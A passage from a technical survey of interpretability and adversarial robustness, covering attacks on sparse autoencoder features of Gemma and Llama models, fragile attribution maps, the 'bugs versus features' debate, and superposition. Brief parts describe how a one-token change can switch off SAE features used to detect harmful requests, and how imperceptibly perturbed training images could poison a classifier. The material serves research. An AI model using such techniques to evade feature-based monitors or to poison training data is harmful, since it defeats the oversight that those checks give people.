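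Altered images produce different activations from ordinary images. Dong and colleagues modelled the usual activations for each class, then measured how unusual an image's activations were for the class the network predicted. This separated altered images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18. So when a bird-head unit responds to an image with no bird in it, the overall pattern of activations is often abnormal, even though the unit's own activation doesn't show this. An attacker who knew about the check could try to make the whole pattern look normal too.

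When an attack changes a network's activations, verbal descriptions based on them can change too. Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, trained a linear model to predict attributes such as "blue head" from a network's activations. For a photograph of a painted bunting, the linear model predicted a red belly and a blue head. After an attack made the classifier mistake the bird for a herring gull, it predicted a white belly and a white head. The new description is wrong, since the bird's head is still blue, but it reflects a real change in the activations. People who compare the description with the photograph can see that something has gone wrong.

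### Do the concepts in a sparse autoencoder stay the same?

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They replaced or added a single token in texts mostly between 5 and 30 tokens long. Some changes only had to move the SAE's features away from those of the original text, while others had to make them resemble the features of an unrelated text. For each goal, they tried to change either all the active features or one chosen feature, giving four scenarios.

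The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on a set of harmful instructions. Overlap is the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. The other models and texts gave similar results.

| Aim of the change | Whole set of active features | One chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Move away from the original text | Overlap with the original fell from 100% to about 20–30% | Could switch off most of the strongest features, but could not switch on the weakest |
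| Resemble an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubled, from under 30% | Could switch most of the chosen features on or off |

The overlap figures are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who chose the best single position would get a larger effect. Li and colleagues think the weakest features were hard to manipulate because many of them are dead, meaning no input activates them. They also switched off features with clear, consistent labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features.

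Li and colleagues argue that the language model itself hardly changed. They trained linear probes on its activations to recognise one broad property for each collection of texts, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a news headline is about business. The share of texts in which the probe missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points after the change. They also read the models' short summaries of the texts, which sometimes differed but rarely reflected the changed token.

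The probe results and a few summaries are weak evidence that the computation stayed the same. A probe for one yes-or-no property can give the same answer while the activations move a long way in other directions, and a few summaries don't measure how much the model's output changed. The attacks also targeted the SAE's features, not the probes, so the probes might have done much worse if attacked directly.

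An SAE calculates its features from the activations alone, so a change in the features always means the activations changed, though perhaps only very slightly. The SAEs for Gemma 2 treat a feature as active only when its reading passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and one feature reads 1.02 while another reads 0.98. If a perturbation swaps these readings, each moves by only 0.04, but the list of active features loses one concept and gains another. If many features sit close to their thresholds, most of the list could change while the model's processing stays almost the same. If the readings moved far instead, the new list would accurately reflect a new internal state. The probes and summaries don't distinguish between these two cases.

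A one-token change may alter a text's meaning considerably, although Li and colleagues assume that texts that differ by few tokens also differ little in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence can negate it, and replacing the main verb of a ten-word instruction can leave it without a clear meaning. A good set of concepts ought to change in such cases.

Their test with synonyms avoids this problem. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, the new versions kept between 66.2% and 73.4% of the original features, depending on the SAE, so about 30% changed although the meaning was nearly the same. The synonyms didn't switch off any of the five strong features that the researchers tracked in each text, so most of the changes were probably among weaker features. But Ladner and Althoff found that changing one word to a synonym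 could replace many of the most active features, so strong features may not be stable in every SAE.

One token can often switch off an SAE feature, which is a problem for anyone using the feature to detect harmful requests, whatever the cause. But the cause affects how the problem can be fixed. A better SAE might solve it if the feature's activations are only crossing a threshold, but it can't help if the model's own representation has changed.

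### Attribution maps that move while the prediction stays

An attack can also change the attribution map without changing the network's answer. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for perturbations that change a map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. They tested three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network's confidence didn't change significantly either. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the most important area on the map was now a cloud above it.

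Even random noise changed the details of the importance maps. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8 steps, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. On a map of 224 by 224 pixels, two random sets of 1,000 would overlap by about 2%. But the noise didn't change the overall shape of the maps much, so a person might not notice the difference. Attacks were far more effective than noise at moving the important area to another part of the image.

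A linear model is immune to this. Its derivative with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, whatever the image, so a map made of derivatives never changes. A very simple nonlinear score is enough to make the map unstable. Let the score be the larger of two pixels:

S = max(x₁, x₂)

At (1.00, 0.99), the score is 1.00 and only the first pixel affects it, so the derivatives are (1, 0) and the map gives the first pixel all the importance. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the score at 1.00 but changes the derivatives to (0, 1), so the map now gives the second pixel all the importance.

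Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should look like. They could perturb a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat, or showed a sentence stating that the map had been manipulated. They tested six methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each. The perturbations were hard to see and did not change the label of any image. They also barely changed the network's class scores, with a median overall change of about 0.001.

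They explain this by the curvature of the surface on which the network's output is constant. In the example with two pixels, all the points with a score of 1 form a corner, where the line x₁ = 1 meets the line x₂ = 1. The vector of derivatives is always perpendicular to such a surface, so it turns by 90 degrees when the image moves around the corner. For a network with smooth components, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

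‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two images with the same output, h is the vector of derivatives rescaled to length 1, d is the distance between the images along the surface, and λ_max is the strongest curvature near them. The map can change a great deal over a very short distance if the curvature is strong, but can't change at all if there is none. Ordinary networks replace negative values with zero, which produces sharp corners like the one in the example. The theorem covers only maps made from derivatives, but the attack also worked on the other kinds.

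The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to round off the corners when calculating the map. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the rule that turns negative values into zero with a smooth curve:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β makes the curve rounder, and values around 1 worked well. The score in the example equals x₁ plus the positive part of x₂ − x₁. With β = 1, its derivatives become about (0.5025, 0.4975) at the first point and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the second, so the map divides the importance almost evenly between the pixels and hardly changes. In the experiments, smoothing restored the original maps of manipulated images. Attacks aimed at the smoothed method itself could still change the maps, but were much less successful. However, the smoothed map is somewhat less faithful because it describes a slightly different network from the one that classified the image.

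In both studies, the explanation changes while the output barely does. But Ghorbani and colleagues insist that the methods aren't broken. A map made of derivatives is correct both before and after the attack, because the network's sensitivity to each pixel has changed. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements of derivatives. The map becomes misleading when people read it as the reason for the label. If the network recognised the truck by its wheels before the attack, it probably didn't start relying on clouds after a perturbation that left its answer and confidence almost the same. However, neither attack had to keep the hidden units constant, so the studies don't establish that every step of the computation stayed the same.

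An attack can also change a network's prediction while the explanation stays much the same. In an example from Gulshad and colleagues, an attack made a network misclassify a red-winged blackbird, yet the attribution map looked quite similar to the one for the unaltered photograph.

### Would the explanation look the same for an untrained network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attribution maps by perturbing the network instead of the image. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps along the way. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could memorise, though it did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

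Maps made of plain derivatives changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did those of Grad-CAM, which uses derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers they randomised. Its maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. Such a map may outline the bird in a photograph, but it doesn't help explain how the network recognises birds.

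Two other methods multiply derivatives, or an average of derivatives, by pixel values, so the shape of the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several parts of the network. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, almost immediately became unrelated to those in the original map, and a person who looked only at the bright areas would have missed this.

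In these tests the computation changed completely, but some explanations hardly changed. This is a different weakness from the one Ghorbani and colleagues found, and a method can have either without the other. Plain derivatives passed the randomisation tests, but a small perturbation can easily redirect them. Guided Backpropagation failed the tests, and Dombrowski and colleagues could still steer its maps by altering the image.

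*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the test that randomises layers from the top because it leaves some properties of the activations nearly intact, so even a faithful map may keep part of its appearance. A noisy map can also score well just because its noise changes each time. The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods whose maps show some change. These criticisms are a weaker defence of a method whose maps don't change even when every layer is random.

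Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random copies reconstructed activations about as well as those for the trained models, and automatic tests rated their features about as easy to interpret. A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on its input words, which may be enough to produce features with readable labels. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and testing how abstract the features are.

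## Are adversarial examples errors or real patterns in the data?

A perturbation that makes a network classify an image as a bird usually looks like noise to a person. The network may be responding to it by mistake, in which case better training might solve the problem. But the perturbation may also contain a faint pattern that occurs in real photographs of birds and helps the network recognise them. In that case the network has learned something true about birds that people can't see.

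Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real patterns in the data explain much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Their experiments started a debate that has narrowed the disagreement but not fully resolved it.

### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than most interpretability researchers do. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

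E[y·f(x)] > 0

Here E means the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[min_{δ ∈ Δ} y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature here is one that is useful on ordinary images but not after the attack.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1) using two measurements. Ear shape, x₁, averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint texture, x₂, averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each class. Within each class, the two measurements are independent and normally distributed. After rescaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can change each original measurement by 0.05, the usefulness of ear shape drops only to 0.67, while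 that of texture drops to −2.83.

The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. Its accuracy compares with that of ear shape alone as follows:

| | Ear shape only | Ear shape and texture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 84% | 92% |
| Attacked images | 83% | under 2% |

Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary had the same formula, but there the second coordinate carried almost no information about the class. Here, using that coordinate halves the errors on ordinary images, so training that rewards only accuracy will favour using it.

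Ilyas and colleagues also calculate what adversarial training would do to a classifier of this kind. An ordinary classifier divides each measurement's average by its variance to get the weight, which gives 1/1 = 1 for ear shape and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for texture. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, with a small L2 budget, adversarial training replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

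where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weight of ear shape hardly changes, at 0.98, but the weight of texture falls from 100 to about 0.9. The classifier then relies almost entirely on ear shape, which makes it harder to fool and less accurate on ordinary images.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real image collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled from beginning to end:

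1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. Give each training image a target class, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Perturb the image in 100 small steps so that the network assigns it to the target class, keeping the L2 length of the change within 0.5.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
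5. Train a new network from scratch on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set appears to contain ordinary cats labelled "deer". Yet the new network trained on it classified clean photographs much better than chance, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned to respond to quirks that clean photographs don't contain, and it would have done no better than guessing.

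| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from visible shapes there would label a clean cat "deer". Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the correct label for 43.7%.

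As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so the perturbations made with it should carry few fragile features. The new networks got 25.2% of clean images right with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. In the shifted case, without strong fragile features to learn from, they gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, for example calling a cat a deer.

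Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. The networks in the original experiment also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately, so they had not just learned peculiarities of the original test images.

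Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the changed image x's label. Any pattern this network does not use should then come from the unrelated image and have no connection with the label. They made a comparison set the same way with an ordinary network.

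| Training | Clean images | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training data made a network considerably harder to fool. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that adversarial examples come only from the training method or the network's design. But adversarial training still worked far better than changing the data.

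Fragile features would also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. However, networks trained on the same task might also make the same mistakes, so transfer alone doesn't show whether adversarial examples are errors or real patterns in the data.

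### Faint visible cues

In the version with random targets, a new network could learn from a faint trace of a visible feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to their critics, using a visible feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attacker can move by 0.1. Random new labels at first have no connection with the feature, but the attack moves every image slightly towards its new label, which creates an average agreement of up to 0.1. When every cat is instead relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the agreement starts at −1 and the attack can only raise it to −0.9, so a network that learned from the visible feature would still learn the wrong answer.

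Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters. He took ten features that small perturbations provably can't change much, all from a linear classifier, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so visible cues probably account for some of the 63.3% accuracy in the original experiment. They may account for more than Goh found, because he used only linear features. With shifted targets, his classifier got 6.81% right, which is worse than guessing. The original experiment's 43.7% accuracy with shifted targets is therefore better evidence for fragile features than its 63.3% with random targets.

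Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. He regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that errors can carry real information. A mediocre network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network that learns this association will classify some real frogs correctly.

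Both sides thus accept that the new network picks up what the first one had learned. Wallace's result does show that learning from wrong labels isn't in itself evidence of invisible features, because a network can learn from something visible, such as a green background. The case for invisible features rests on the shifted labels, where only a small perturbation connects a picture of a cat with its new label in a way that is also correct for clean images.

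### Adversarial examples that really are mistakes

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make perturbations without any real pattern in them. An ordinary attack on a picture of a dog might make it slightly bluer to turn it into a "plane", because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, he trained ten more networks on the same data and looked for a perturbed image x that minimises

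L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, and the second keeps the other networks predicting y. He then tried the perturbations on a freshly trained network, and repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a fresh network | New network gave the correct label | New network gave the shifted label |
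|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations make one network misclassify images almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing that helps it classify clean images correctly, so they are errors of the first network in the ordinary sense.

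The rows for the ordinary attacks also qualify the original result. With the max norm, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so it relied more on visible shapes than on fragile features. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the network had clearly relied more on fragile features. Nakkiran used a different network, larger L2 perturbations and only ten attack steps, and any of these could explain the difference. Fragile features were present in both experiments, but how strongly a network relies on them seems to depend on the details of the setup.

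Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern that could help a classifier. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale of −1 to 1, a linear classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised 99.9% of its training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical images, which leaves a decision boundary close to almost every image.

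His other objection is that the definition above counts a feature as useful and non-robust even when its usefulness comes entirely from a robust part. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all real data, such as Tanay and Griffin's x₁ + 100x₂. Goh (2019) describes the same kind of contaminated feature in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*.

Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but point out that their experiment rules it out. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless term, x₂. A new network trained on the relabelled images would then associate the useful term, x₁, with the wrong class and fail on clean images. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition suggests, but fragile features still lack a precise definition.

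Engstrom and colleagues say their position always allowed for some adversarial examples being mistakes. They argue that fixing those mistakes won't be enough to prevent attacks, because an attacker can still use the fragile features that help a network classify ordinary images. Nakkiran's examples don't contradict this argument.

### How much of each?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit mistakes. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after an attack on the original. They then divided the change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation affects little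 besides the attacked network, and they call such cases adversarial bugs.

For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the max-norm budget was 3/255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the budget RobustBench uses. Attacks with very small budgets therefore often exploit mistakes, while those with larger budgets nearly always change something that other copies of the network also respond to.

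Copies with the same design and training method could share a mistake that has no basis in the data, and the score would wrongly count it as a real feature. Two other findings make the distinction more convincing. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes to perturbed images. Images made with Nakkiran's method returned to their original label 85.7% of the time, while those from an ordinary attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time, much as a real photograph would keep its own.

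They also reduced the mistakes by using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even if the network's weights change slightly. It cut the share of low scores at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But removing many of the mistakes left the features that the copies share as fragile as before, as Engstrom and colleagues would predict. The average L2 change needed to alter those features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

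The same measure helps explain why networks trained on the rebuilt images are less robust than adversarially trained ones. At 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured an accuracy of 2.0% for networks trained on the rebuilt images and 61.6% for adversarially trained ones. Over 90% of the successful attacks on the first group scored above 0.1. The rebuilt images apparently still contained fragile features, and networks given ordinary training on them still learned those features.

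The evidence favours real patterns as the larger part of the explanation, at least for image classifiers and the usual limits on perturbation size. The strongest result is that networks can learn to classify clean images from perturbations with shifted labels, which would be very unlikely if the perturbations were pure mistakes. Nakkiran proved that pure mistakes exist, but he had to add a term to the attack to produce them reliably. Neither result shows how a network stores its features, and some researchers suspect that packing too many features into one layer creates separate weaknesses.

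### Do people notice the same patterns?

If fragile features are real, people might respond to them too, though only weakly. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that people can often recognise patterns in adversarial perturbations once the noise is removed. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, which mostly cancels noise that differs between networks and leaves any patterns the networks share.

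The averaged perturbations often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark or a frog. People who saw only these averages, scaled to make them visible, chose the correct class from 20 options for 80.7% of them, compared with 5% for guessing. An image classifier identified the correct class for 56.0% of the averages but only 5.5% of the perturbations from a single network.

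The averaged perturbations were also much stronger attacks. Menn and colleagues adjusted every perturbation so that it changed each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested four networks:

| Change to the photographs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Perturbation from a single network | 63.3% |
| Averaged perturbation | 13.2% |
| Averaged perturbation, only inside the object's outline | 32.2–37.0% |
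| Averaged perturbation, only in the background | 60.6–69.0% |

The last two rows cover three attack methods, and the two above them cover only one. In an earlier version, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) reported that random noise of the same size did not change the networks' answers.

These attacks succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer, and they mostly worked by weakening what was already in the picture. The averaged perturbation resembles a faint negative of the shark, so adding it reduces the shark's contrast. Attacks that target a particular wrong class more often add features of that class.

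In the 2022 version, Menn and colleagues presented this as evidence against the view that attacks depend on features people can't identify. The more careful 2023 version doesn't rule out other causes. That caution seems right, because an outline shows where a perturbation acts but not what it changes there. If a network recognised sharks by an invisible texture on their skin, an attack on that texture would also leave a shark-shaped mark. Averaging over 270 networks also removes anything specific to one network, which would include the kind of mistake that Nakkiran produced.

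A more direct test is whether perturbations change people's answers. Menn and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues attacked several networks at once, after giving each a first layer that imitates the retina. When people saw the altered images for 60 to 70 milliseconds, their accuracy fell by about 10%. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that this leaves the brain little time for the slower processing that normally corrects a first impression. People seem to be slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, though perturbations designed for networks can reduce a network's accuracy almost to zero.

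### Doing what training rewarded

A network that relies on fragile features isn't malfunctioning, because its training rewarded correct labels and these features help it label new photographs correctly. People wanted it to recognise a cat by things like its ears and tail, but nothing in the training procedure specified this. Unlike the grass that some classifiers use to find cows, a fragile feature can keep working in every ordinary photograph and fail only when somebody attacks the network.

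Nakkiran points out that this also creates a risk during training. If a network learns the right answers from images perturbed towards the next class, with labels shifted to match, then it should learn answers shifted the other way from the same images with their correct labels. An attacker who could imperceptibly alter every image in CIFAR-10 might thus make a network mistake each class for the one before it, such as cats for birds, 43.7% of the time. Anyone who inspected the training set would see normal-looking images with correct labels. Nakkiran derives this prediction from the original results and didn't test it separately.

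Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on fragile features. They count *Feature Visualization* among the methods whose constraints hide patterns that help a network classify ordinary photographs.

That conclusion is a little too strong if it means that such a network can't be understood. Researchers can measure how much a fragile feature contributes to accuracy, train a network on it and test whether other networks share it, without knowing what the feature looks like. But some of what a network has learned may never correspond to anything people find intuitive.

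Tools that look only for human concepts will miss patterns that people can't see. An attribution map may correctly highlight a cat's fur without showing whether the network responds to the fur's visible texture or to a pattern too faint to see. Network dissection relies on concepts that people have labelled, which can't include these invisible patterns. A unit could match "bird head" well even if much of its accuracy comes from an unlabelled pattern.

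## Does packing many features into few dimensions cause adversarial vulnerability?

Fragile patterns in the data help explain why attacks on image classifiers work, but they don't explain how a network stores those patterns. A layer usually has far fewer units than there are features worth detecting, and features seem to share units as a result. Some interpretability researchers suspect that this sharing, which makes networks hard to interpret, also causes adversarial examples, perhaps most of them.

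### Storing more features than there are dimensions

A layer's number of dimensions is the length of its activation vector. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that some rule must be able to recover each feature with reasonable accuracy. Without this requirement, a layer that scrambled its features beyond recovery would also count as superposition.

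In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer stores feature 1 along (1, 0), feature 2 along (0, 1) and feature 3 along (0.6, 0.8). When an input contains only feature 1, the activations are (1, 0), and reading them along the third direction gives 0.6. Feature 3 seems partly present although it is absent, and this false signal is called interference.

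To get the general formula, let a_i be the amount of feature i in the input and v_i its direction, with length 1. The layer's activations are the sum

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

where M is the number of features. Reading feature j means multiplying h by v_j. Since v_j·v_j = 1, the result is

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The remaining terms are interference, each equal to another feature's activation times that feature's overlap with feature j, v_j·v_i. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, every overlap is zero and the reading is exact.

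Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Two sparse features can even share one dimension if they point in opposite directions, an arrangement called an antipodal pair. The dimension then holds h = a − b, where a and b are the features' values. Replacing negative values of h with zero gives a, and doing the same with −h gives b, unless both features occur together. Shi and colleagues' survey notes that a purely linear reading of the same layer would lose at least half of each feature's variance, so removing the negative values is essential.

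### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that an attacker can change every feature by 0.1, and that 100 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.05. Changing the target feature itself adds 0.1 to its reading. Changing the others adds

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

so five sixths of the total shift of 0.6 comes from features that may have nothing to do with the target. If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead of raising them and gets the same total.

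On an ordinary input, perhaps two of the other 100 features are present at full strength, which adds 0.1 to the reading. A network can learn to subtract 0.1 from the reading and replace anything negative with zero, which removes this interference. The attack adds 0.6, so 0.5 remains after the subtraction. Without overlaps, the same attack would add only 0.1, and the subtraction would remove all of it.

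The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with the overlaps between features in place of the small weights. If a perturbation slightly raises many unrelated features that overlap with a direction matching "bird head" on photographs, their small contributions could add up and make that direction respond to an image without a bird.

The size of the effect depends on how one measures the attacker's budget. Changing 101 features by 0.1 each raises the reading by 0.6, and the change has an L2 length of about 1. An attacker limited only by that length could raise the reading by 1 by changing the target feature alone. The best mixture of target and other features raises it by about 1.12, so overlaps of 0.05 help this attacker very little. Larger overlaps help more. If 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.2, and the best attack moves a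 reading about 2.2 times as far as it would without overlaps.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can change all these features at once. An attacker changes an image classifier's input pixels, and the layers between the pixels and the features determine whether a faint change to the pixels can raise 100 features by 0.1.

### Vulnerability rises with superposition in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea in very small networks whose features they chose themselves. The input x is a list of artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

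h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, W is a matrix of weights whose columns are the feature directions, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. When features are common, the network stores only as many as it has dimensions and ignores the rest. When features are rare, it stores more than it has dimensions, and their directions overlap.

Multiplying the two steps shows how each input affects the rebuilt version of the first feature. The weights are (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, where ε is a small overlap. An attacker can use every entry in the second set. More training data would not remove the overlaps, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

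Elhage and colleagues attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition increased, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks from the weights because gradient-based attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where the ReLU outputs zero about 99% of the time and leaves no gradient to follow. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

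In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at sparsities from 0 to 90% to vary the amount of superposition. Their main attack added a little noise to escape the flat regions of ReLU and then took one step along the derivative. Vulnerability again rose with superposition.

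The one exception was that vulnerability dropped at the point where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this drop, but the formula for a reading suggests a reason. Each feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small overlaps. How easy a network is to fool therefore depends on the arrangement of its feature directions as well as the amount of superposition.

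Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in the other direction, training new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This made the networks harder to fool, and at the same sparsity they stored fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained networks. In the pair compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference on average as the adversarially trained one. Elhage and colleagues had tried something similar with a weaker attack and found that removing superposition entirely required perturbations 80% as long as the input.

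The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis think some patterns of overlap are more dangerous than others, but adversarial training may also help in ways unrelated to overlap.

### A task where the correct answer is known

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a classification task where the correct label can be recomputed after any perturbation. Reconstructing a list of numbers involves no label that should stay the same when the list is perturbed. In their task, the inputs form k groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into m dimensions and then calculates k scores. If m is smaller than k, the class directions have to overlap.

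For a perturbation of limited L2 length, the best way to raise the score of class k relative to class j is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

W_e contains the weights that compress the inputs, and w_k and w_j are the readout directions for the two classes. Each input changes in proportion to how well its direction aligns with the difference between w_k and w_j.

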